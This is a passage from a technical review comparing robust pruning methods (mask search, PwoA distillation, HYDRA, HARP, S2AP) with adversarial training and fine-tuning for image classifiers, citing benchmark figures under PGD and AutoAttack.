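so the search computes the same gradient, on the same adversarial examples, and multiplies it by the weight. Suppose ∂L/∂w is −2, which means that the loss would fall if the weight were higher. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 0.7 gains 0.14 in score and becomes more likely to stay. A weight of −0.7 loses 0.14 and becomes more likely to go, and deleting it raises its value from −0.7 to 0. In both cases the search pushes the network in the direction in which adversarial training would have moved the weight. It just has to move in jumps.

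Some masks even allow the same choices as certain forms of weight training. *Masked Random Noise for Communication Efficient Federated Learning* (2024) describes an extension by Koster and colleagues in which a mask entry can be −1, 0 or 1, so the search can also reverse a weight's sign. If every weight in a layer has the same magnitude a, such a mask can set each one to −a, 0 or a, exactly the choices available when training a network with three-valued weights from scratch. An ordinary mask can only set a weight to zero or leave it unchanged.

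The practical differences are real, though, and they mostly concern what happens after the search.

| | Adversarial training | Mask search |
|---|---|---|
| What the optimiser adjusts | p weights | p scores, which determine p zeros and ones |
| Storage for VGG16 | About 61 MB for each network | About 1.9 MB for each mask, plus the parent |
| Several networks from one parent | Each needs its own weights | Each needs only its own mask |
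| Attack on every batch | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled images | Yes | Yes |
| Norm and budget chosen in advance | Yes | Yes |

The storage figures assume four bytes per weight and one bit per mask entry. Five robust versions of VGG16, perhaps for five different budgets, would take up about 306 MB as separate networks but 71 MB as one parent with five masks. A random parent needs almost no storage because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a single random seed can recreate all its weights. Fu and colleagues rely on this when they switch between several tickets from one random network.

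The search for these sub-networks still uses an attack. Liu and colleagues describe training their models for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 and using PGD to generate adversarial examples "during training". Their networks also contain normalisation layers, whose running averages come from the data, so even a network with frozen weights stores a few fitted numbers besides the mask.

Fu and colleagues' claim is still correct as worded, because it concerns adversarial training *of the weights*. Shortening it to "robustness doesn't need adversarial training" makes it misleading.

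### How much does the search learn?

The two views differ more seriously on where the information in a robust sub-network comes from. The search only has to find this information if it is mostly in the parent network already, but has to learn it, much as training does, if it comes from the adversarial examples.

A mask can hold a lot of learned information. Specifying which half of 15.3 million weights to keep takes about 15.3 million bits. The labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images take up about 166,000 bits (50,000 × log₂ 10), so the mask could in principle store every label about 90 times over. Even at 99% sparsity, specifying the mask takes about 1.2 million bits.

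Zhou and colleagues showed that a search can make use of this freedom. They worked with small networks and random weights, and measured only clean accuracy. In most of their searches, gradient descent adjusted each weight's probability of being kept. They compared the learned masks with masks from a simple rule, which trains a copy of the network and keeps the random weights whose trained values are large and have the same sign. In both cases below, they replaced every random weight with a constant of the same sign, and with the learned masks they also rescaled the weights to make up for the deleted ones.

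| Data and network | Mask from the simple rule | Learned mask | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 86.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, two convolutional layers | 37.4% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 39.7% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, six convolutional layers | 41.0% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

With a random mask, the MNIST network's accuracy stayed at chance, about 10%. Learned masks came within about 3 percentage points of the accuracy of trained weights in every network tested. On the two larger CIFAR-10 networks, the masks overfitted so much that Zhou and colleagues had to stop the search early. The search could overfit only by storing details of the training images in the mask.

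*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) applies the same kind of procedure, which it calls "mask training," to a trained network, but its goal is a sub-network that relies less on spurious correlations, where a feature often accompanies a class in the training data without being part of it. As in HYDRA's table, the search objective determines which quality the sub-network acquires.

Sehwag and colleagues measured more directly how much a robust mask search depends on data. They pruned a VGG16 to 99% sparsity and varied the number of CIFAR-10 images in the search from ten to the full training set. With no images, the mask is the magnitude mask that the search starts from, and robust accuracy after fine-tuning was 34.1%, compared with 41.7% for the standard search. A small number of images brought little of this gain. Robust accuracy began to improve at around 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set,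 and continued to improve as they added more.

If the right mask were nearly obvious from the parent's weights, a few hundred images should have been enough to find it. It took thousands, which looks more like an ordinary learning curve. But any method that selects among so many candidate masks needs data, so this alone doesn't settle whether finding the mask is a form of adversarial training.

They also varied the search from one to 100 epochs. About five epochs were enough for large gains, and further epochs added less and less. This somewhat favours the other view, because adversarial training from random weights takes much longer: Sehwag and colleagues used 100 epochs. But even five epochs require at least 250,000 attacks on images, each with ten gradient steps.

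Both of these experiments started from an adversarially trained parent and measured robustness after the surviving weights had been fine-tuned. The search therefore added 7.6 points to a network that was already robust. In the normally trained VGG16, the search had to produce all 43.5 points. It may well need more images and epochs in that case, but nobody has published the same curves for it.

The same ablations also show how far choosing a mask can substitute for updating weights. At 99% sparsity, the search alone gave 35.8% robust accuracy before any fine-tuning, slightly more than the 34.1% from magnitude pruning followed by adversarial fine-tuning. The parent network was again adversarially trained, so the search was preserving robustness that pruning would otherwise have destroyed.

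### Experiments that could separate the two views

The most informative experiment would be to search for sub-networks without using adversarial examples. If the search still found robust ones, their robustness would come from the parent network or from sparsity, and the comparison with adversarial training would fail. Sehwag and colleagues have already run such a search on a normally trained VGG16. It produced the sub-network with 95.0% clean accuracy, at the same sparsity as the robust one, but their table doesn't report its robust accuracy. Running AutoAttack on that sub-network alone would help considerably in answering the question.

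Existing evidence suggests that it would score close to zero. The nearest equivalent, the domain-aware mask of Sazdar and colleagues, scored below chance under PGD at 8/255. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) reviews studies that prune without adversarial examples, and the ones that reported a benefit had not tested it with PGD. The review also covers a 2018 study by Wang and colleagues, in which neither the pruned networks nor the originals withstood PGD.

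A low score would not rule out every search that doesn't use attacks. For example, a search could favour masks with small layer norms, which would at least test whether something other than adversarial examples can identify a robust sub-network.

A second experiment would test whether robustness lies in the structure by keeping a robust ticket's mask, drawing new random weights for the surviving connections, and attacking the result without any training. If robustness came from the pattern of connections, much of it should survive. Zhou and colleagues' results make this unlikely. When they gave the surviving weights of ordinary lottery tickets new values and trained them, the networks did well if each weight kept its original sign and worse otherwise. A mask seems to work by selecting weights with useful signs.

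The third comparison would start two runs from the normally trained VGG16, with the same attack and the same number of epochs. One run would use the adversarial examples to search for a mask, and the other would use them to fine-tune the weights. Thorsteinsson and colleagues' adversarial fine-tuning took three epochs, whereas HYDRA's standard search on CIFAR-10 takes 20. If fine-tuning reached 43.5% sooner, the main reason left for choosing the mask would be that it leaves the parent network's weights unchanged.

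## Can a pruned network keep its parent's robustness without new adversarial examples?

The robust mask searches in the last two sections run an attack on every batch of images. Someone who starts from an adversarially trained network might hope to avoid this, because the attacks were already run during its training. *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples* (Jian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical case. One group uses a lot of computing power to train a large robust network, then publishes it. Another group wants to prune it for a small device but lacks the computing power for adversarial training. This is meaning (c), and the main obstacle is the fine-tuning that usually follows pruning.

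### What ordinary fine-tuning does to a robust network

Thorsteinsson and colleagues compressed an adversarially trained ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned it on ordinary images. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy (under 20-step PGD at 8/255) in per cent.

| Network | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Not compressed | 85.72 / 57.22 | – |
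| Filters pruned | 74.95 / 35.31 | 89.31 / 3.26 |
| Quantized to 8 bits | 85.64 / 58.08 | 90.75 / 3.98 |

Compression did not reduce the quantized network's robustness, so fine-tuning alone accounts for the 54-point loss. Clean accuracy rose in both cases, so checking only that would suggest the fine-tuning had gone well. When Thorsteinsson and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned network on adversarial examples instead, it reached 57.13% robust accuracy, about the same as its parent.

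The usual loss, cross-entropy, explains why this happens. Suppose a robust network classifies a picture of a cat as "cat" with probability 0.72, "dog" with 0.27 and "truck" with 0.01. The answer is already right, but raising the probability of "cat" would still lower the loss, so fine-tuning keeps changing the weights. The loss is computed only on clean images, so the network can come to rely on patterns that make it more confident on those images but that an attacker can easily alter.

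Barsbey and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can itself make a network vulnerable. They pruned filters from an adversarially trained ResNet18 and fine-tuned it until it converged. Compared with the same networks before fine-tuning, robustness fell much faster than clean accuracy as they pruned more. They attribute this to the imbalance between large and small weights that their theory describes.

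More surprisingly, Barsbey and colleagues got the same pattern when the fine-tuning was adversarial. This seems to conflict with the recovery to 57.13% that Thorsteinsson and colleagues reported, but they reported it for a single level of pruning, while Barsbey and colleagues varied the level. Adversarial fine-tuning may restore robustness after moderate pruning but may not fully restore it after heavier pruning. The two groups also fine-tuned differently, since only half the images in Barsbey and colleagues' batches were adversarial.

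### Copying the parent's outputs

Jian and colleagues saw the same collapse when they pruned a robust Wide ResNet to 75% sparsity with cross-entropy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Clean accuracy rose from 88.24% to 93.59%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 52.61% to 0.00%. Under FGSM, the pruned network was still 48.47% accurate.

Their method, PwoA, doesn't train the pruned network on the correct labels. It uses self-distillation, in which the pruned network learns to reproduce the outputs of its own unpruned parent:

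$$L_D(\theta)=\tau^2\,\mathbb{E}_X\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(h_\theta^{\tau}(X),\,T^{\tau}(X)\big)\Big],\qquad T^{\tau}(x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(T(x)/\tau\big)$$

T(x) is the list of the parent's output scores for image x, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The pruned network's probabilities, h, come from its own scores in the same way. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. Dividing the scores by the temperature τ, which is 30 here, brings the probabilities of different classes closer together.

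Suppose the parent's scores for the cat picture are 4 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". At a temperature of 1 these give the probabilities above, and at 30 they give 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31. Now suppose a pruned network also scores "cat" at 4, but scores "dog" at 0 and "truck" at 3. Cross-entropy is the same for both networks, because it depends only on the probability of the correct class. The distillation loss is about 2.9 for the pruned network and would be zero for an exact copy of the parent. The pruned network therefore has to preserve the order and spacing of the parent's scores for all the classes.

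It isn't obvious that this preserves robustness, because PwoA compares the outputs only on unperturbed images. As in the earlier argument about approximating a robust network, matching outputs on those images doesn't guarantee that they match on perturbed ones.

A plausible reason the method still works is that the pruned network starts from the parent's weights. If no weights were removed, the distillation loss would be zero from the start and leave the network unchanged, while cross-entropy would still change it. With pruning, the remaining weights have to move, but only far enough to make up for the deleted ones. This would also explain why the method gets worse at high sparsity, where the remaining weights have to change more and agreement with the parent on clean images is weaker evidence of agreement near them. To test this, one could distil the same parent into a network with the same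 architecture but random starting weights. If that network also became robust, it would suggest that the robustness comes more from the parent's outputs than from its weights.

Jian and colleagues' results with both losses together fit this explanation. They added cross-entropy to PwoA while pruning a robust CIFAR-100 network to 75% sparsity, and kept the distillation loss weight at 1,000 throughout.

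| Weight on cross-entropy | Clean accuracy | FGSM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.92 | 36.70 | 26.44 |
| 0.01 | 61.74 | 36.87 | 25.31 |
| 0.1 | 65.03 | 36.03 | 22.52 |
| 1 | 78.66 | 40.64 | 0.08 |

Giving the correct labels more weight raises clean accuracy but lowers accuracy under AutoAttack. Accuracy under FGSM again does not show this drop.

### The Hilbert-Schmidt term

PwoA adds a second loss that tries to gain some robustness from the ordinary images themselves. It uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of how strongly two quantities depend on each other. For a batch of n images, the estimate for the labels Y and the outputs Z of one layer is

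$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(Y,Z)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_Y H K_Z H)}{(n-1)^2}$$

K_Y is a table of how similar the labels are for each pair of images, and K_Z is the same kind of table for the layer's outputs. Multiplying by H subtracts the averages, and the trace (tr) then adds up the products of matching entries. The result is large if images with similar labels also have similar outputs, and vice versa.

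Suppose four pictures show a cat on grass, a cat on a sofa, a dog on grass and a dog on a sofa. In each similarity table, an entry is 1 if the two pictures match and 0 otherwise. After centring, every entry is 0.5 or −0.5. If the layer groups the pictures by animal, its table equals the label table, all 16 products of corresponding entries are 0.25, and HSIC is 4/9, or about 0.44. If the layer groups them by background, half of the products are 0.25 and half are −0.25, so HSIC is zero.

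The loss sums this measure over all L layers, once for the input X and once for the labels:

$$L_H(\theta)=\lambda_x\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z_l)-\lambda_y\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Z_l)$$

Minimising it makes each layer depend less on the image and more on the label. This trade-off is called an information bottleneck, because the layers should let through only what the classification needs. An attack changes the image, so a layer that depends less on the image's details should pass on less of the change. But HSIC measures dependence averaged over ordinary images, so it can easily miss the single worst direction that an attacker looks for.

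### How PwoA finds the mask

The complete objective is λL_D + L_H, subject to a limit on the number of weights in each layer. To enforce this limit, Jian and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which keeps a sparse copy of the weights alongside the real ones and repeats three steps:

1. Train the real weights on ordinary images, with a penalty for their distance from the sparse copy.
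2. Make a new sparse copy by keeping the largest weights in each layer and setting the rest to zero.
3. Add the remaining difference between the two to a running total, which strengthens the pull on weights that have not yet reached zero.

If a layer has the weights 0.8, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and may keep two, the first sparse copy is 0.8, −0.5, 0 and 0. The penalty then pulls the last two weights towards zero while the distillation loss adjusts all four to preserve the parent's outputs. The network can therefore adapt to losing weights before they are removed. This stage takes 50 epochs for the CIFAR networks. The method then fixes the mask and fine-tunes the surviving weights for another 100 epochs with the same objective, still without running an attack.

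### How much robustness the pruned network keeps

The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 for the robust Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The parent scored 52.61%.

| Loss, computed on ordinary images | 75% sparsity | 87.5% | 93.75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cross-entropy and HSIC | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Distillation | 48.26 | 44.87 | 42.01 |
| Distillation and HSIC (PwoA) | 49.03 | 46.09 | 43.33 |

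Most of the improvement comes from distillation. The HSIC term adds only 0.77 to 1.32 points to that here, though it also helped at all three sparsities on both MNIST and CIFAR-100. Jian and colleagues ran each setting once and reported results for the best loss weights they found, so the term's true gain may be smaller.

On MNIST, HSIC seemed to achieve more by itself. Adding it to cross-entropy at 75% sparsity raised AutoAttack accuracy from 0.00% to 47.49%. The same network scored 89.78% under ten-step PGD, a gap of 42 points between the two attacks, while the parent's gap was only 6 points. The larger gap suggests that some of the pruned network's apparent robustness was gradient masking.

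PwoA's clean accuracy stayed between 88.5% and 88.7%, slightly above the parent's, even at 93.75% sparsity, where it lost 9.28 points of robustness. When a fifth of the training images were adversarial, that loss shrank to 4.17 points. So the pruned network had the capacity to recover more than half of the lost robustness, but it needed adversarial examples to do so.

Starting from a robust parent also seems better than training a small network from scratch. Jian and colleagues adversarially trained a Wide ResNet for 100 epochs, with fewer filters per layer and about as many weights as the 93.75%-sparse network. PwoA beat it by 10.47 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.35 on CIFAR-100. Some of this advantage may come from the parent's training method, LBGAT, which is more elaborate than the PGD training used on the small network.

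The PwoA paper also compares its method with APD, an earlier method that uses adversarial examples but distills from a parent that isn't robust. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 at 75% sparsity, PwoA reached 49.61% accuracy under ten-step PGD, while the APD paper reported 45.61%, with similar clean accuracy. The figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that a robust parent can contribute more to robustness than adversarial examples during pruning.

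Jian and colleagues updated the weights without adversarial examples, but they considered both clean accuracy and robustness when choosing which version of each pruned network to report, and robustness can't be measured without an attack. Using attacks only for this choice takes far less computation than attacking every training batch. Still, someone who couldn't run any attacks would have to choose the loss weights and the stopping point without measuring robustness.

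### The later AutoAttack scores

Piras and colleagues tested PwoA at higher sparsities and on other networks, again with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Data and network | Parent | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 49.48 | 45.35 | 41.25 | 28.95 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 45.09 | 30.49 | 26.39 | 15.43 |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 42.08 | 42.66 | 39.50 | 29.58 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 44.62 | 38.95 | 35.20 | 21.46 |

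On ResNet18, inheritance works well at moderate sparsity and fails at high sparsity. The CIFAR-10 network loses about 4 points at 90% sparsity and over 20 at 99%. The SVHN network loses nothing at 90% but 12.5 points at 99%.

A lack of capacity can't explain the whole loss at 99% sparsity. HARP, which fine-tunes adversarially and also learns how many weights each layer should keep, started from the same CIFAR-10 ResNet18 and still scored 45.50% at that sparsity. At 90% it scored 45.40%, practically the same as PwoA, so adversarial examples made no measurable difference there. At 99%, the adversarial examples or the better division of weights among layers added over 16 points.

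Another method, RADMM, helps distinguish these two explanations. It prunes with ADMM and keeps an equal share of weights in every layer, as PwoA does, but it uses adversarial examples. At 99% it scored 37.21%, only 7 points below its own, weaker parent. This suggests that both factors matter and that the adversarial examples account for at least half of the gap.

VGG16 on CIFAR-10 failed differently, because its clean accuracy also fell, from 80.18% to 67.50% at 90% sparsity. It was no better when Piras and colleagues deleted only half of the structures in a structured version of the method (66.33% clean, 30.15% robust). Pruning half of a VGG16 should not lower clean accuracy by 14 points, and RADMM did it with almost no loss. PwoA's settings, which Jian and colleagues had tuned on other networks, may have been wrong for this one. Whatever the cause, users can't assume that a pruned network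 will keep its parent's robustness, even at moderate sparsity.

Structured pruning also reaches the limit at a lower pruning rate. Deleting 90% of the ResNet18's structures left 28.56% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as deleting 99% of its individual weights. This is a serious restriction on ordinary hardware, where a network needs structured pruning to run much faster.

### Reusing a robust parent on a new task

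A published robust network would be even more useful if its robustness carried over to images and classes it wasn't trained on. Fu and colleagues searched for CIFAR-100 masks in a parent adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. The sub-networks they found did worse than those from a random parent, by 1.68 points when the search kept 5% of the weights, although adversarially trained parents had given the best sub-networks on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained parent's advantage therefore seems tied to the task it was trained for, at least when the surviving weights can't adapt to the new one.

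*Robust Tickets Can Transfer Better* (2023) hypothesizes that sub-networks drawn from robust pretrained models reach higher accuracy on new tasks than sub-networks drawn without regard to robustness. The reasoning is that adversarial training removes redundant features and leaves ones that agree better with human perception, which should be more useful on other tasks. Higher accuracy would not show that the new classifier resists attacks, although the paper's title may suggest that it does. If the sub-network goes through ordinary fine-tuning on the new task, the results of Thorsteinsson and colleagues suggest that it will lose much of its robustness.

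One way to avoid this is to freeze the pretrained layers and train only a new final layer. Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-100 with increasing pressure towards a few dominant filters, then used this method to adapt them to CIFAR-10 and measured their robustness. The networks trained under more pressure were less robust on the new task as well. Frozen layers can therefore pass on a weakness that comes from making a network easy to prune, even to a task they were not trained on.

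## How does adversarial fine-tuning compare with robust pruning under the same test?

Fine-tuning on adversarial examples can make a normally trained network fairly robust, so it is an obvious alternative to searching for a pruning mask. Fine-tuning on ordinary images can instead remove a network's robustness. Both adversarial fine-tuning and mask search require an attack on every batch, but adversarial fine-tuning only updates the weights and stops after a few epochs. Most pruning methods designed for robustness require much more computation because they train adversarially both before and after pruning. None of the studies below compares the two approaches on the same network, so they can only be compared indirectly, using full adversarial training as a reference point and AutoAttack scores.

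### A few adversarial epochs for an ordinary network

Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, argued that much of adversarial training is wasted or even harmful. When they trained a ResNet18 adversarially on CIFAR-10, its robustness kept rising on training images but peaked early and then fell on test images. The two diverged when the schedule reduced the learning rate (the step size for weight updates). Their explanation is that the network has to give the right answer throughout a box around every training image, and CIFAR-10 has too few images for this, so the network fits those boxes very closely without becoming more robust on new images.

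If the later epochs mostly do this, a network may not need many adversarial epochs. Jeddi and colleagues therefore start from a network trained on ordinary images and train it on PGD examples with a schedule they call "slow start, fast decay". The learning rate starts low, so that the network can adapt without losing what it has learned, and then drops quickly, before much overfitting can occur. They reported higher clean and robust accuracy than leading adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The approach also works for networks whose original training would take too much computation to repeat adversarially, such as one trained on a billion weakly labelled images.

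However, resistance to PGD is not certified robustness and does not guarantee resistance to every attack that uses first-order gradients, although they treat it as both. AutoAttack's rescaling-invariant attack also uses first-order gradients and can break networks that withstand PGD. A claim to beat adversarial training therefore needs a stricter test than PGD.

### The same fine-tuning after compression

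Thorsteinsson and colleagues used part of AutoAttack to test adversarial fine-tuning on compressed networks. They trained a WideResNet and a vision transformer on ordinary images from six datasets, compressed both models, and fine-tuned them for three epochs on adversarial examples with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

The two forms of compression were filter pruning at 80% sparsity and 8-bit quantization, which keeps every weight but rounds it to one of about 256 evenly spaced values. For example, if a layer's weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the values are about 0.0039 apart, and a weight of 0.1234 becomes 0.1216. Sparsity was set at 80% because, on FashionMNIST, pruning at that level and 8-bit quantization gave similar accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning.

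The table shows robust accuracy (%) under the two AutoAttack gradient attacks that maximise a loss. Leaving out the other two attacks makes the test slightly easier than the full AutoAttack.

| Data and network | Ordinary training | Full adversarial training | 8-bit, then fine-tuned | 80% pruned, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, WideResNet | 51.03 | 92.24 | 92.43 | 91.82 |
| MNIST, transformer | 31.56 | 77.06 | 74.25 | 74.08 |
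| FashionMNIST, WideResNet | 4.96 | 9.44 | 11.25 | 9.56 |
| FashionMNIST, transformer | 13.84 | 24.22 | 22.10 | 24.44 |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 6.51 | 38.37 | 38.76 | 35.46 |
| SVHN, transformer | 0.39 | 21.38 | 27.45 | 17.42 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.63 | 15.89 | 17.09 | 15.65 |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 0.92 | 10.93 | 13.25 | 18.40 |

The compressed networks are at most 4 points less robust than the fully adversarially trained one, and several are more robust. But the full adversarial training was poor. On FashionMNIST, it left the WideResNet below the 10% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-10, the WideResNet scored 15.89%, while the dense ResNet18s that Piras and colleagues started from scored between 43.5% and 49.5%. (The paper's main table gives 19.99% for what should be the same WideResNet, which is still far lower.) The training lasted only 20 epochs and used an optimiser without momentum,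 a standard way to speed up learning.

After full adversarial training, the WideResNet scored 2.00% on CIFAR-100 and 0.22% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. After pruning and three adversarial epochs, it scored 4.98% and 7.47%. Thorsteinsson and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training was suboptimal on these two datasets. Their results therefore show that a short adversarial stage can match a weak version of full adversarial training, but not that it can match a good one.

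The smaller ResNet18 experiment on CIFAR-10 is more encouraging. The pruned network reached 56.99% after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with 57.22% for full adversarial training. But these results are for 20-step PGD, and only the larger experiments included AutoAttack.

Compression doesn't seem to contribute to the robustness. On FashionMNIST, a small network with full adversarial training scored 82.51% under PGD. Adversarial fine-tuning of the normally trained version gave 77.53% without compression, 76.74% after pruning, and 75.40% after tensor decomposition, which replaces a large array of weights with a product of smaller ones. The robustness comes from the adversarial examples, and pruning makes the network smaller with some loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, that loss included clean accuracy, which was 50.41% for the pruned WideResNet and 60.24% for the adversarially trained one.

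### HYDRA's three steps and HARP's extra freedom

HYDRA and the methods that followed it are designed to keep as much of a robust parent's accuracy as possible. On CIFAR-10, HYDRA adversarially trains the parent for 100 epochs, searches for a mask for 20 epochs, starting from the magnitude mask, and then adversarially trains the surviving weights for another 100 epochs.

Older methods used the same first and third steps but deleted the smallest weights in between. Sehwag and colleagues compared several ways of producing a sparse VGG16 for CIFAR-10. They tested each network against 50-step PGD at 8/255, under which the dense parent scored 51.9%.

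| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact network trained adversarially from scratch | 45.6 | 42.3 | 24.6 |
| Magnitude pruning | 47.7 | 45.2 | 34.1 |
| Mask search from random scores, best of four | 45.2 | 42.5 | 36.8 |
| HYDRA | 49.5 | 48.7 | 41.7 |

At 90% and 95% sparsity, HYDRA's search beats magnitude pruning only if it starts from the magnitude mask. So the size of a weight in a robust network is a useful guide to its importance, but the search does best by making some exceptions, keeping some small weights and deleting some larger ones, which magnitude pruning can't do.

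HYDRA deletes the same share of weights in every layer. According to Piras and colleagues, the later method HARP, by Zhao and Wressnegger, learns a separate sparsity for each layer, along with importance scores that determine which weights in that layer survive. It adds penalty terms to the robust loss so that the layers together meet the target for the whole network.

Liu and colleagues stopped pruning an equal share of every layer in their random networks for the same reason. At 99% sparsity, that approach would leave only 17 of the 1,728 weights in a typical first layer. If that layer has 64 filters, at least 47 of them would have no weights left, no matter how the method ranks the weights.

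### One attack for all the methods

Piras and colleagues found 11 usable implementations of robust pruning methods and ran them on two architectures, two datasets and several sparsities. They tested the pruned networks with AutoAttack on the whole test set. The next table gives robust accuracy for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. FlyingBird prunes during a single adversarial training run, so it has no separate parent.

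| Method | Dense parent | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | – | 39.69 | 37.57 | 30.04 |
| Magnitude pruning with LAMP | – | 42.19 | 39.94 | 36.98 |
| HYDRA | 46.92 | 43.34 | 42.45 | 38.80 |
| HARP | 49.48 | 45.40 | 45.69 | 45.50 |
| FlyingBird | – | 46.49 | 46.10 | 42.02 |

HARP's score hardly changes between 90% and 99% sparsity, although the network loses nine tenths of its remaining weights. HARP and FlyingBird both optimise how many weights each layer keeps, and on CIFAR-10 they were the only two of the ten unstructured methods to stay above 40% at 99% sparsity. Robust scratch tickets came last on ResNet18, where the search for them probably failed.

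This benchmark has no score for adversarial fine-tuning of a normally trained, pruned network. The nearest result is from Thorsteinsson and colleagues, whose WideResNet scored 15.65% with 80% of its filters pruned. The benchmark's structured pruning methods scored 37.85% to 45.21% on ResNet18 at 75% sparsity. The pruned WideResNet had only three epochs of adversarial training, which may explain some of the gap, but a dense WideResNet scored about the same after 20 epochs with the same training set-up. A fairer test would prune a normally trained ResNet18, fine-tune it with Jeddi and colleagues' schedule and evaluate it with the full AutoAttack.

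The ranking of the pruning methods also depends on the perturbation budget. Piras and colleagues used an attack that finds the smallest change to each image that causes a misclassification, so a single run gives accuracy at every budget. Of the top three methods, HARP was the most robust at small budgets, FlyingBird was usually the most robust around 8/255, and HYDRA was the most robust at large budgets.

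TwinRep achieved most of the best CIFAR-10 results for structured pruning. It replaces each weight with a product of two trainable numbers and prunes during adversarial training. With 90% of ResNet18's structures removed, TwinRep scored 44.30% and HARP scored 41.59%. On ordinary hardware, this structured pruning result is more useful than a slightly higher score from removing scattered individual weights.

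### Why the share per layer matters more than a complex criterion

LAMP, short for layer-wise adaptive magnitude pruning, is a cheap way to let layers keep different shares. It gives every weight the score

$$\text{score}(w_i)=\frac{w_i^2}{\sum_{j:\,|w_j|\ge|w_i|} w_j^2}$$

where the sum covers the weights in the same layer that are at least as large. The method then deletes the lowest scores across the whole network. Suppose one layer has the weights 3, 2 and 1, another has 0.5 and 0.4, and two weights have to go. Ranking by size alone deletes the whole second layer and cuts the network in two. The LAMP scores are 1, 0.31 and 0.07 in the first layer and 1 and 0.39 in the second, so LAMP deletes the weights 1 and 2. The largest weight in a layer always has a score of 1, which protects every layer from being emptied.

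LAMP uses no attacks or learning, but it improved magnitude pruning on ResNet18 by 2.50 points at 90% sparsity and 6.94 points at 99%. On VGG16, it added between 4.6 and 5.6 points. At 99% sparsity on ResNet18, magnitude pruning with LAMP beat five of the benchmark's ten unstructured methods, and HYDRA's mask search was only 1.82 points ahead. Piras and colleagues note that papers proposing complicated ways to choose weights rarely compare them with magnitude pruning, so nobody could tell how much the complexity helped.

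HARP's lead over HYDRA in the benchmark exaggerates the value of learning what share of its weights each layer should keep, because HARP started from a more robust parent. In *S2AP*, Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran both methods from the same training set-up, with a ResNet18 parent that scored 49.36% under AutoAttack. HARP led HYDRA by 1.31 points at 80% sparsity, 2.71 at 90%, 5.34 at 95% and 6.14 at 99%. The lead grows with sparsity, probably because equal shares do the most damage when a small layer has very few weights left.

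### How far the original papers overstated robustness

Many of the original papers relied mainly on PGD. Piras and colleagues compared those scores with their own AutoAttack results at the same or similar sparsities. These figures are for unstructured pruning of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The original RADMM score is for 93.75% sparsity, so it may overstate robustness by more than this comparison shows.

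| Method | Sparsity in the benchmark | Original score, PGD | Benchmark score, AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADMM | 90% | 47.00 | 43.68 | 3.32 |
| RobustBird | 90% | 49.09 | 43.35 | 5.74 |
| TwinRep | 90% | 49.30 | 42.93 | 6.37 |
| FlyingBird | 90% | 50.97 | 46.49 | 4.48 |
| FlyingBird | 95% | 49.62 | 46.10 | 3.52 |

With structured pruning included, the differences on ResNet18 ranged from 1.70 to 6.37 points. The attack accounts for only part of these differences, because Piras and colleagues reproduced the pruned networks with the available code, and a new training run can turn out worse than the original.

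PGD also overstates the robustness of dense networks, by almost 4 points for the adversarially trained networks of Fu and colleagues and of Sehwag and colleagues. Most of the error therefore cancels out if the pruned and dense networks are tested with the same attack. The error matters most when someone compares a pruned network's PGD score with a dense network's AutoAttack score, which can hide a 4-point loss.

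### Images close to the decision boundary

A score alone doesn't show which images a network stops classifying correctly after pruning. Piras, Pintor, Demontis and Biggio studied this in *Samples on Thin Ice* (2023), which they describe as a re-evaluation of HYDRA and RADMM focused on how pruning changes the decision boundary.

Images that already have a narrow margin should be most at risk. Suppose the smallest successful attacks on three images are 8.5/255, 12/255 and 20/255, so the dense network is robust on all three at a budget of 8/255. If pruning moves the boundary 1/255 closer to each image, all three become easier to attack, but robust accuracy falls only because of the first, which can now be attacked within the budget.

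Two pruned networks can therefore have the same robust accuracy at 8/255 but very different margins. This also suggests an easy check before pruning, which is to count the test images whose margins are only slightly above the budget. If there are many, even a small shift in the boundary can lower robust accuracy by several points.

### S2AP and the instability of the mask

A mask search can be sensitive to very small changes in the scores. Suppose a layer keeps two of four weights, whose scores are 0.900, 0.501, 0.500 and 0.200. A change of just over 0.001 in one score replaces the second weight with the third, and the loss can jump. S2AP tries to find scores for which such changes do little harm:

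$$\min_{s}\ \max_{\|z_l\|\le\gamma\|s_l\|}\ \hat L\big(w\odot M(s+z,k)\big)$$

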